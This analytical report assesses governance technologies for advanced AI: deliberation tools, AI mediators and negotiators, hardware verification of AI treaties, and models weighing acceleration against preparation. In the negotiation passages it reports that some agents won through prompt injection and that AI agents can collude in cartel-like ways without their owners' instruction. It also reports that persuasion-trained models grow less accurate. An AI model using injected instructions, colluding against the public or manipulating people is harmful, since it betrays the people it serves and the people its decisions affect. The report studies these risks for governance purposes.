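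The study had 5,734 participants in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points over the process. The revised statements took account of dissenting views while reflecting the majority's position. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population.

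The preference is real but small, since 50 per cent would mean no preference. The human mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive to write well, and a professional facilitator might have done better, especially in a live conversation. The machine does not check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement. Because the developers trained it to produce text that people endorse, it may tend to produce wording vague enough for people to interpret differently.

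The method leaves out much of what Habermas meant by deliberation. The members never question each other or have to defend their reasons, and nothing depends on the result. The virtual assembly was a useful replication, but the same team ran it with the same machine. A harder test would involve an independent team, a decision that people have to live with, and participants with strong reasons to resist agreement. Negotiators from two governments or two AI companies would have such reasons and would also answer to people outside the negotiation.

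### Polis and Community Notes

Two older systems have been used outside the laboratory. One, Polis, is a website where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to one another, which removes most opportunities for quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that are popular in every group. In 2015 a Taiwanese public consultation used it to discuss how to regulate Uber. Supporters and opponents of the company agreed on some points, such as insurance and licensing, and the government used the results in its new rules.

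This is better evidence of influence on policy than any laboratory trial of the Habermas Machine. But the participants chose to take part, the results did not bind officials, and nobody knows what rules Taiwan would have adopted without Polis. Officials may also have been most willing to use Polis on subjects they were still undecided about.

Researchers have measured the effects of Community Notes more closely. The social network X lets users write notes that correct or add context to a post, and displays a note if people who usually disagree both rate it as helpful. The system began under the name Birdwatch, as its builders recall in an interview, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, in *The Making of Community Notes*. In simplified form, it predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

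*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate notes, and *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is how well the user's viewpoint matches the note's. *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for these factors, and X displays the note if *i*ₙ is high enough. Suppose 80 of 100 raters lean left. A note that pleases 95 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the rest would have 77 per cent approval. A note that pleases 70 per cent of each side would have only 70 per cent, but the system would favour it because its support does not depend on viewpoint.

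Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked about 40,000 posts on X for which users had proposed notes. They combined the records of similar posts to estimate what would have happened to each post without a note. Reposts fell by about 46 per cent and likes by about 44 per cent after a note appeared. The reduction over a post's whole life was much smaller, because most people had seen the post before the note appeared. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) had earlier found no clear fall in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced Community Notes widely, and they also attributed this to the delay before notes appeared.

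Requiring agreement across viewpoints makes the system difficult for one side to control, but it also keeps most notes off the site. X displays fewer than one in ten, and notes on the most divisive subjects have the most trouble qualifying. AI could speed up the process by drafting notes within minutes, though raters would still need time to judge them. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) reports that programs had begun to write notes on X, with human raters still deciding which to display.

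### AI as mediator and negotiator

AI can take part in a negotiation either as a neutral mediator or as an agent for one side. In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Jinzhe Tan and colleagues asked language models and people how a mediator should intervene in 50 written disputes. Judges who did not know which responses came from the models rated the models' choice of intervention as at least as good as the people's in 62 per cent of cases, and their messages as at least as good in 84 per cent. Because the disputes were invented, the study could not test whether the advice would have settled them.

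*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better on every main measure, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share for themselves. Some entrants succeeded by methods with no close human equivalent, such as prompt injection, in which a message contains hidden instructions that the other side's AI may obey.

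An agent can also serve its owner badly. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025), AI agents bargained for buyers and sellers, and users of weaker models got worse deals. Some agents went over budget or accepted unreasonable prices. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built the same year, buyers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so sellers gained far more from answering quickly than from offering better quality.

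These experiments show that AI agents can reach many agreements when both sides know what they want and a third party enforces the deal. But governments negotiating over AI development may be unsure of their own priorities, may disagree about the facts, and have no court to enforce an agreement. An unequal result would also matter more. A country that suspected its rival of having a better agent might refuse to use one at all.

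### Forethought's proposals

*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) introduces a Forethought series that describes a wider set of possible tools. The tools for collective epistemics (how a society works out what to believe) would extend Community Notes to the whole internet, mark misleading rhetoric, trace claims to their sources and record how often public figures have been right. Forethought estimates that a note on a short post would cost between 1 and 10 cents, trivial for a post with thousands of readers. It expects trust to be the harder problem, because people with poor records would attack the ratings and might set up rival ones.

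Forethought proposes three kinds of tools for strategic awareness: forecasts on demand, analysis of public information about what powerful organisations are doing, and automated scenario planning. A planning tool would simulate a situation hundreds of times, with AI playing the main actors and a referee deciding the effects of their choices. A ministry could use it to look for weaknesses in a proposed AI law. But nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then, and any bias in the referee would affect every simulation. The tool would therefore be more useful for identifying possible outcomes than for estimating how likely they are.

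Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes tools for reaching agreements. One tool would interview 3 to 300 people separately, map their disagreements and revise a proposal until it had broad support. Another would give each party an AI delegate that learns the party's preferences and negotiates through a neutral mediator. The paper also sketches tools for cheap arbitration, for introducing people with compatible aims, and for confidentially checking that each side is keeping its promises.

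People can gain by lying to the neutral mediator, and better AI can't fully solve this problem. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £100, a seller would accept £60, and the mediator sets the price halfway between the limits they report. Honest reports give a price of £80. A buyer who claims a limit of £70 pays only £65, but if the seller's real minimum were £75, the same lie would prevent a deal that suited both. Economists have proved that no mediator can find every worthwhile deal and also make honesty each side's best strategy, unless it has outside money to spend. Forethought hopes for systems in which people could rarely profit from lying, or would find it hard to do so. It also says that today's technology can't provide the security that high-stakes negotiations need, and that nobody has worked out how to make a delegate serve its user's real interests instead of merely pleasing the user.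 It suggests starting with minor matters, such as the office thermostat.

### Collusion, misplaced trust and manipulation

Forethought thinks careful development of these tools would do more good than harm, but isn't certain. Tools that help people cooperate will also help some of them cooperate for harmful ends. AI companies could use confidential negotiation to collude against the public, and a small group could use it to plan a coup. A program that helps legislators find and close loopholes in a constitution could also help a plotter exploit them. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that tools for making binding commitments could encourage extortion by making threats credible, or lock in important choices before people understand them well enough.

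The agents might also collude without instruction from their owners. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can develop cartel-like strategies, and considers how to adapt human remedies such as audits, penalties and rewards for whistleblowers. It can be hard to tell which agent was responsible, and an owner can copy or alter an agent after a penalty. It is also hard to distinguish collusion from useful cooperation, which a regulator would have to do before allowing AI companies to coordinate on safety.

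Misplaced trust is a more ordinary risk, and perhaps a more likely one. Officials who have seen a program predict elections well may trust it on AI progress, where forecasters have done badly. Unequal access is also a risk, because if forecasts keep improving with more computing power, the richest companies and governments will have the best ones and could use them to outmanoeuvre regulators.

The strongest evidence of danger concerns persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An AI mediator needs much the same abilities, because it has to understand what people care about and find words they will accept.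 Someone who controlled the mediator could use those abilities to lead a group towards a chosen result, and the members might think they were simply reaching agreement.

Persuasive AI can also be less truthful. In an earlier study with almost 77,000 participants, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model to persuade could make it up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the model's claims less accurate. High agreement or user satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a tool has helped people judge well. Forethought suggests testing for bias by asking a model the same question twice, changing only which company or ideology would benefit, and checking whether the answers differ.

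### A checklist for judging a tool

A funder can apply four tests to any of these tools. For a mediation tool, the equivalent of accuracy is how faithfully it represents people's views in disputes that are new to it.

| Test | Good evidence | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on fresh questions | Results on questions with no known answer, compared with current experts and any market price, and reported separately for AI policy | Results on past events, or an average over unrelated subjects |
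| Use by actual decision-makers | Officials consult the tool before deciding, on questions they chose themselves | Sales, pilot projects or praise from volunteers |
| Effect on decisions | Offices with the tool make different and better decisions than similar offices without it | More agreement or greater confidence |
| Resistance to capture | Outsiders can audit the tool, hired attackers have failed to bias it, and opposing parties have equal access | The supplier's promise of neutrality |

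Testing whether forecasts affect decisions need not be expensive. A funder could offer a forecasting service to 20 regulators, with ten chosen at random to receive it first. Officials at all 20 would record what they intended to do about each question, and those with the service would do so again after seeing the forecast. If hardly any of them changed their plans, improving the forecasts' accuracy would be a poor use of the next grant.

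## Assessing technology for verifying agreements on AI

Negotiation tools may help two governments find terms that suit both, but each may still refuse to sign unless it can check that the other complies. Governments have used *verification technology* for this purpose in nuclear arms control for more than 60 years, so we have better evidence about its political effects than about those of cognitive enhancement or brain emulation.

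### Why rivals may refuse a limit that both want

Suppose countries A and B would both rather limit AI training than race, but each would gain an advantage by secretly exceeding the limit. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

| | B keeps the limit | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A exceeds it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If neither country can check on the other, both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses the game to explain how a lack of verification can rule out deals that both sides want.

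Suppose a country that cheats is caught early with probability *p*, and that both countries race if this happens. If B keeps the limit, A can expect 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 5 − 4*p*, from cheating and 3 from complying, so complying is better if *p* is above 50 per cent. This threshold rises with the gain from undetected cheating. If that gain were lasting dominance, worth 21 instead of 5, *p* would have to be above 90 per cent.

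False alarms also raise the threshold. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a mistaken accusation will end an agreement both countries are keeping, compliance is worth only 2.6, and *p* has to be above 60 per cent. Verification makes restraint reasonable for a country that expects restraint from its rival, but even very good detection does not guarantee cooperation, because a country that expects its rival to cheat still does better by racing.

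### The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963

In the summer of 1958, scientists from Western and communist countries met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. They proposed about 170 posts on land and others on ships. Aircraft could collect radioactive debris from tests in the air, but detecting underground tests required seismometers, which also record earthquakes.

The scientists' main method was to check which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. If the signal is weak, background vibration can hide the first movement. The scientists estimated that their network would leave 20 to 100 events a year that could be either earthquakes or explosions of at least 5 kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the sites to find out which they were.

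American, British and Soviet diplomats began negotiating a treaty that October, and all three countries stopped testing soon afterwards. In January 1959 the United States presented data from its latest underground explosions, which suggested that small tests would be harder to identify than the scientists had thought. This made inspections more important just as the two sides were disagreeing about them. American officials wanted around 20 a year on Soviet territory, and Soviet leaders suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

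In 1960 President Eisenhower proposed banning only those underground tests large enough to identify reliably. The Soviet government showed interest but wanted a pause in smaller tests as well. In May Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane, and the summit where the leaders might have settled the matter collapsed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. By early 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand to seven inspections a year and the Soviets had offered three, but the two sides got no closer.

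The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could rely mainly on its own instruments. It left out underground tests and required no inspections. Both countries conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

This result had other causes besides limited seismology. Public alarm about fallout, which scientists had found in milk and children's teeth, gave governments a strong reason to stop atmospheric tests first. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager to agree on something. Weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing. Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where doubts about verification gave opponents a respectable argument. Better instruments would have weakened that argument, but the laboratories would still have wanted to test.

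### Satellites and the limits of 1972

The United States first recovered film from a spy satellite in August 1960. By the end of the decade, both superpowers could count each other's missile silos and watch submarines being built without the other's consent. The agreements they signed in May 1972 restricted missile defences and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal what those satellites were meant to observe.

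Satellites avoided the dispute over inspectors and also influenced what the two sides chose to limit. A photograph could show a silo but not how many warheads its missile carried. The agreements limited launchers, and both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile. Leaving this option open was partly deliberate, since the United States was ahead in multiple warheads and did not want to give them up. Politics also mattered, since the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missile numbers, missile defence was expensive, and both governments wanted better relations.

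### What the AI proposals could establish

Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly concern chips, because training a leading model takes many thousands of them and software is much easier to hide. These proposals differ in what they could prove.

The simplest proposal is to count the chips. Each country would declare its data centres and register the chips inside, and inspectors would check a random sample. If 1 per cent of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking new chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Cameras could then show whether chips had left a building.

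Chips could also report their location remotely. A trusted server sends a coded challenge and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. Several servers together could place it in a particular country. But neither counting nor locating a chip shows what it is computing.

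Inspectors could use records of computing work to check for banned training runs. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm what the chips did for 7 million of them, 200,000 remain unexplained. Inspectors would add up the unexplained hours across the country and compare the total with what a banned training run would need.

Verifiers could check the records by re-running a sample of the declared work. Monitors on the cables between chips would compute a short code, or fingerprint, from the data passing through. If the re-run produced the same fingerprint, the record would be accurate. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes having each side repeat the work on computers it trusts, then comparing the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*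 (2026) outlines a design for a device to record the traffic.

The most ambitious proposals would let a government check a model without seeing it. In *confidential computing*, a protected part of a chip runs code that both sides have inspected and releases only the result. This could show that a model had passed an agreed safety test while hiding the model from the examiner and the test questions from the developer. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which each party kept its data private. For state secrets, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides would guard and inspect. A country would use digital fingerprints made during the original work to prove that it had brought the right data there.

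*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining such technical methods with staff interviews, whistleblower protection and ordinary intelligence work. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). That is above the 50 per cent threshold in the example but just below the 90 per cent needed when the prize is lasting dominance. The paper also points out that proving a country has followed a technical rule does not prove the rule makes AI safer.

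### How soon the tools could be ready

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty were the least mature. The table combines his review with the others.

| Method | What it could show | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and chip registry | Declared chips are where their owner claims | Inspections possible now, registry in under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
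| Remote location | Roughly where a chip is | Software version soon, with servers costing under $1 million over several years (Ansari); secure version at least two years away in 2024 (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Network monitors | Whether records of work are accurate | Perhaps several months of focused effort (Harack and colleagues) |
| Meters built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread (Ansari) |
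| Confidential checks | Whether a model or its training met a rule | Usable now for commercial secrets, a few years for a more robust system (Harack) |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Some hidden activity | Closest to ready, but of uncertain effectiveness (Baker and colleagues) |

These are expert judgements, and some already look optimistic. The two years that Scher and Thiergart allowed for secure location have passed, and in April 2026 Ansari still classed the tamper-resistant version as needing research. Network monitors have reached the pilot stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its work on a system that re-runs computations on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. It also describes a start-up's test site where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. In November,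 *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether the electric current drawn by an H200 could help check its owner's claims about what it was doing.

Harack and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but that five years of serious effort would make this possible. They were less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expected the same effort to allow only limited verification. They also concluded that countries could already verify some simpler agreements, such as one to pool resources for a joint project.

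Meters built into chips would be ready between 2032 and 2034 if companies started now. The chance that AI will have automated coding by then is over 70 per cent on the short forecast, while the chance that AGI will exist by then is under 20 per cent on the long one. Inspections and add-on monitors are therefore the better prospects if advanced AI is close. They also seem unlikely to speed up AI much, because a device that records network traffic does not help anyone train a stronger model.

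### Demand in 2026

On 28 July 2026, senior figures from all the major AI developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to Amodo, they asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Amodo builds such tools, so it has an interest in demand for them. The request is still notable because the signatories' own companies would be among those monitored, although none of them committed to accept a limit by making it.

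In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the US calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) gives a similar account.

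These plans cover warnings and the exchange of methods, not limits on training or visits to data centres. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that before a warning channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He expects the talks to help mainly by building confidence. The talks could also give engineers from both countries a reason to test monitoring equipment together, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988, when they measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites.

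### Secrets and the power to switch off

Inspecting AI facilities raises a concern much like the Soviet fear of spies. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, so an inspector who can see what a data centre is doing may learn military secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment and allowing a delay between the computing work and its inspection. Harack adds that software can delete everything except the result of the check, which a human inspector can't do.

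With this approach, countries have to trust equipment instead of inspectors. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a country might suspect that a rival's chips contain hidden functions. They prefer separate monitors, which the two sides could build together using older technology. Harack thinks current confidential computing is unsafe against a determined great power, so for now the confidential methods suit commercial models better than military ones.

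A related objection is that verification could concentrate power. Some designs would make chips stop working unless an authority kept renewing their licence. Whoever controlled the licences could shut down another country's AI industry, and Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable. Scher and Thiergart would like chips to be in fewer places to make monitoring easier, but this would also make the chips easier to seize. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring only projects that use thousands of advanced chips, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. With those safeguards, verification would intrude on private life far less than the universal surveillance Bostrom considered as a defence against biological weapons. Smaller countries might still object to a system in which two superpowers decided who could train large models.

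### If AI needs fewer chips

Verification through hardware becomes harder as developers learn to build equally capable systems with fewer chips. If a dangerous system needed 100,000 chips today and that number halved every year, it would need about 3,000 after five years, and many more organisations could afford them.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined which parts of a verification system would fail first. They expect that inspectors could keep monitoring known chips and tracking new ones from the factory, though at greater cost. Finding undeclared sites would become impractical much sooner, because small sites resemble ordinary buildings. So far, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the sites of only 15 per cent. A government should do better, because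 it has legal powers and Epoch AI looked only for large sites.

This objection is also a reason to start early. If countries tracked every new chip from a certain date, they would need to search only for chips made before then, and these would gradually become obsolete. Each year of delay means more untracked chips. Tracking is feasible because only a small number of factories make advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this may not last.

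### Whether political will is the real limit

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were because its civilian and military uses are difficult to separate, newcomers can develop it more easily, and governments expect both wealth and military strength from it. He describes verification as impossible, which is a stronger claim than the technical reviews support. But those reviews mostly cover what countries could do if they wanted to. Scher and Thiergart assume a worldwide commitment like America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Harack and colleagues accept that without political will AI computing will remain largely unverifiable.

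The later history of test bans supports Dasdan on this point. Seismology improved greatly after 1963, partly because the US government funded it through Project Vela. In 1996 countries completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with a planned network of more than 300 monitoring stations. Most of the stations now operate, but the treaty has never entered into force because the United States, China and several other countries that must ratify it first have not done so.

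Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think governments should build the means to halt dangerous AI development even though they may not yet want to halt it. They believe that AI will probably cause a catastrophe otherwise, but people who don't share that view can still see the value of having the option. Political will can appear suddenly, while monitoring equipment takes years to develop. The superpowers signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it covered only the kinds of test that they could already detect without inspections.

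## Weighing the effects against each other

An assessor who has judged each effect of a technology separately still has to combine them. One simple way is to express every effect as a change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, and add them up:

net reduction in risk = *q* × *b* − *a* × (*d* − *s*).

Here *q* is the chance that the technology affects governance before advanced AI arrives, and *b* is how much it reduces AI's step risk if it does. *a* is how many years earlier AI arrives because of the technology (written as *a* × *c* in the discussion of coupling). Each of those years adds *d*, the step risk that another year of preparation would have removed, but avoids *s*, one year's state risk.

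### A worked sum

Suppose *q* is 0.3, *b* is 4 points, *a* is 1 year, *d* is 0.5 points and *s* is 0.1 points. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 points. Losing a year of preparation adds 0.5 points of risk and avoids 0.1, a net increase of 0.4. Overall, the technology therefore reduces the risk by 0.8 points. The increase counts even if the technology arrives too late to help, because the research may speed up AI along the way. If *q* falls below 0.1, the expected benefit is less than 0.4 points and the technology increases the risk overall.

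The table compares this case with two others, keeping *d* and *s* the same.

| Technology | *q* | *b* | *a* | Net reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 points |
| Negotiation tool that needs a stronger general AI model | 0.8 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.2 points |
| Network monitor for data centres | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 points |

The negotiation tool is by far the most likely to be ready in time, but it increases the risk because its developers bring AI forward by two and a half years. If they brought AI forward by two years instead, the tool would leave the risk unchanged. The monitor doesn't speed up AI, so its result doesn't depend on *d* or *s*.

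Whether a technology increases or reduces the risk can also depend on when advanced AI arrives. In a second example, the technology is certain to work but would first affect governance in 2051, and the other inputs are the same as in the first example. On the short forecast described earlier, there is a 2 per cent chance that advanced AI will not have arrived by then, and the technology increases the risk by 0.3 points. On the long forecast, the chance is 59 per cent, and the technology reduces the risk by 2 points. With a weight of 80 per cent on the short forecast, the technology reduces the risk by only 0.1 points overall.

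### What the sum leaves out

If a technology makes advanced AI arrive sooner, it has less time to be useful beforehand, so an assessor has to estimate *q* after accounting for *a*. The sum compares a world with the technology to one without it, so a funder whose grant would only make the technology arrive sooner should count only how much the grant raises the chance that it arrives in time.

Treating *d* as constant is another simplification. McAleese guessed in 2022 that each year of work on alignment would lower the risk from AI by about 1 point. He expected progress to slow as easy discoveries ran out, but he also expected more researchers to join and their experiments to become more relevant as AI approached its final form. He assumed these factors roughly cancelled out.

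Using Toby Ord's estimates, McAleese put the total state risk at only 0.003 percentage points a year. He put the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies at about 8 per cent this century, or roughly 0.08 points a year. These technologies pose mostly step risks, but an assessor should add to *s* any that an earlier superintelligence would prevent.

The sum also leaves out the structure of the AI industry. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that the risk depends partly on market structure, resource limits, and the institutions that influence how developers divide their effort between speed and safety. An earlier technology that drew more companies into the race could therefore change *d* as well as *a*. Finally, the sum counts only catastrophe and leaves out the benefit of curing diseases with AI, which is central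 to Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch.

### Models of growth and existential risk

In the sum, bringing AI forward is harmful whenever *d* is larger than *s*. Some economists have argued that faster technological progress in general usually makes humanity safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) first assumes that the hazard rate, the yearly chance of a human-made catastrophe, depends only on the level of technology. Humanity passes through each level once, so faster progress means less time at each.

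Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2 per cent a year during a stage of technology that lasts 50 years. The total hazard is 0.1, which gives a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If progress were twice as fast, the stage would last 25 years and the chance would be 4.9 per cent. The chance of survival over the whole future is e⁻ˣ, where x is the total hazard. If x is infinite, catastrophe is certain and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. If x is finite, acceleration lowers it, even when the yearly hazard rises for a while. Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, because the yearly hazard stays at its present level for ever.

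This argument gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption to make technology safer. The hazard rate becomes

δ = δ̄ × *A*^α × *x*^β,

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that society keeps, and δ̄, α and β are constants. As people become richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar proposed pattern in pollution. Long-term survival is possible in this model only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. In technical terms, a parameter called γ must be above 1, as many economic estimates suggest.

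In their simulation, the hazard is now about 0.1 per cent a year, technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Advancing technology by ten years immediately would raise that chance by about 0.7 points. That is 0.07 points for each year of progress, about a seventh of the 0.5 points assumed for *d*. So even if the model is right, accelerating technology by a year helps much less than another year of preparation, unless preparation achieves very little.

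The result can change when risk comes from developing new technology instead of living with it. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time exposed to it, so it multiplies the total hazard by 2^(ζ − 1).

| Value of ζ | Effect of doubling the speed on total risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% |
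| 1 | No change |
| 1.5 | Rises by 41% |

When ζ is 1, each experiment carries the same risk whenever it takes place, as in Russian roulette. Society can then reduce the total risk only by making experiments safer or stopping before the most dangerous ones. If the planner is already making the best possible sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration reduces risk even at higher values of ζ, up to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the simulation. One reason is that the model lets a single safety measure cover many experiments, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does, unlike safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration would increase the risk in other plausible models.

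*Existential Risk and Growth*, as revised in December 2025, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025). The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) took the paper to mean that slowing progress usually makes civilisation less safe. That goes too far if the slowdown affects only AI, because the 2024 result holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, including protective tools and policies.

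Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety does not speed up along with dangerous technology. The hazard from technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, where *t* is time, while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and divide that hazard by (1 + *t*)². If *k* is 0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If people accelerate only the dangerous technology and *k* rises to 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. An earlier technology that speeds up AI without speeding up safety research or regulation is much closer to this example than to balanced growth.

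Critics also doubt that governments would respond to danger as the planner does. According to *Summary*, an online digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, the 2020 version of the growth model wrongly treated consumption as the source of risk, when the worst dangers probably come from technology. The 2024 version makes technology the source, but still relies on richer societies to pay for safety. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that fear of conquest can lead a country to develop dangerous technology however rich it is, an objection that fits the race to build AI well.

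*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world run by transformative AI where nobody reduces the risk, and finds that faster growth raises the yearly chance of extinction. Whether growth is safe therefore depends heavily on how institutions respond to danger. Supporters of verification and forecasting tools hope to improve those institutions.

### How much a year of preparation could achieve

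In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines how extra time could improve safety. His model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. A company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI, and safety research. State risk accumulates while the company operates each AI model, and step risk comes from advancing to a stronger one. Slowing down therefore adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, unless the company uses the time for safety research.

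Gan takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. On these assumptions, a company that put all its computing power into safety could halve the hazard in 2.9 months. It would need about 5.8 halvings to keep the risk below a ceiling of roughly 1 per cent a month, which would take at least 17 months. If a 12-month delay would let a rival catch up, the company has 30 months in total. It can't meet both the ceiling and the deadline if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

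One plan that could meet both is to do only safety research at first and then repeat the normal development path. By then the company would have more computing power, so it could do this with a smaller share of it and use the rest for safety research. If safety research were just productive enough for this plan to work, the remaining risk would be 8 per cent. A delay of a year or less would then have cut the risk by 67 percentage points, more than 100 times the value of *d* in the worked sum.

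The difference arises partly because Gan's company devotes the time and nearly all its resources to safety, using AI that is already very capable. A technology that brings AI forward by a year might remove a year of earlier research on weaker systems, which is probably worth much less, rather than shorten that period. But a verification system that allowed governments to agree on a well-used pause could have a *b* far above 4 points. Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is, so his result is better evidence about which factors matter than about the size of the benefit.

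### Disputes about what counts as safe

To use the sum, an assessor must be able to tell whether *b* is positive. Nielsen gives several examples where this is hard. Some people think brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective because they would help people keep up with AI, while others think they are obviously dangerous because a company or government could use them to control people. A nuclear force that can survive a first attack deters war, but it could also destroy another country. Some people hope geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, will protect the world from warming. But Bostrom has warned against forms that would let one person change the climate alone, and critics fear geoengineering could disrupt the Indian monsoon.

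Nielsen also discusses Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. It looked defensive, but opponents feared it would make an American first strike more likely. A shield could save lives in a war and still increase expected deaths by making war more likely. For example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a war that would kill 100 million people. A shield that halved the deaths but tripled the chance of war would raise expected deaths from 10 million to 15 million.

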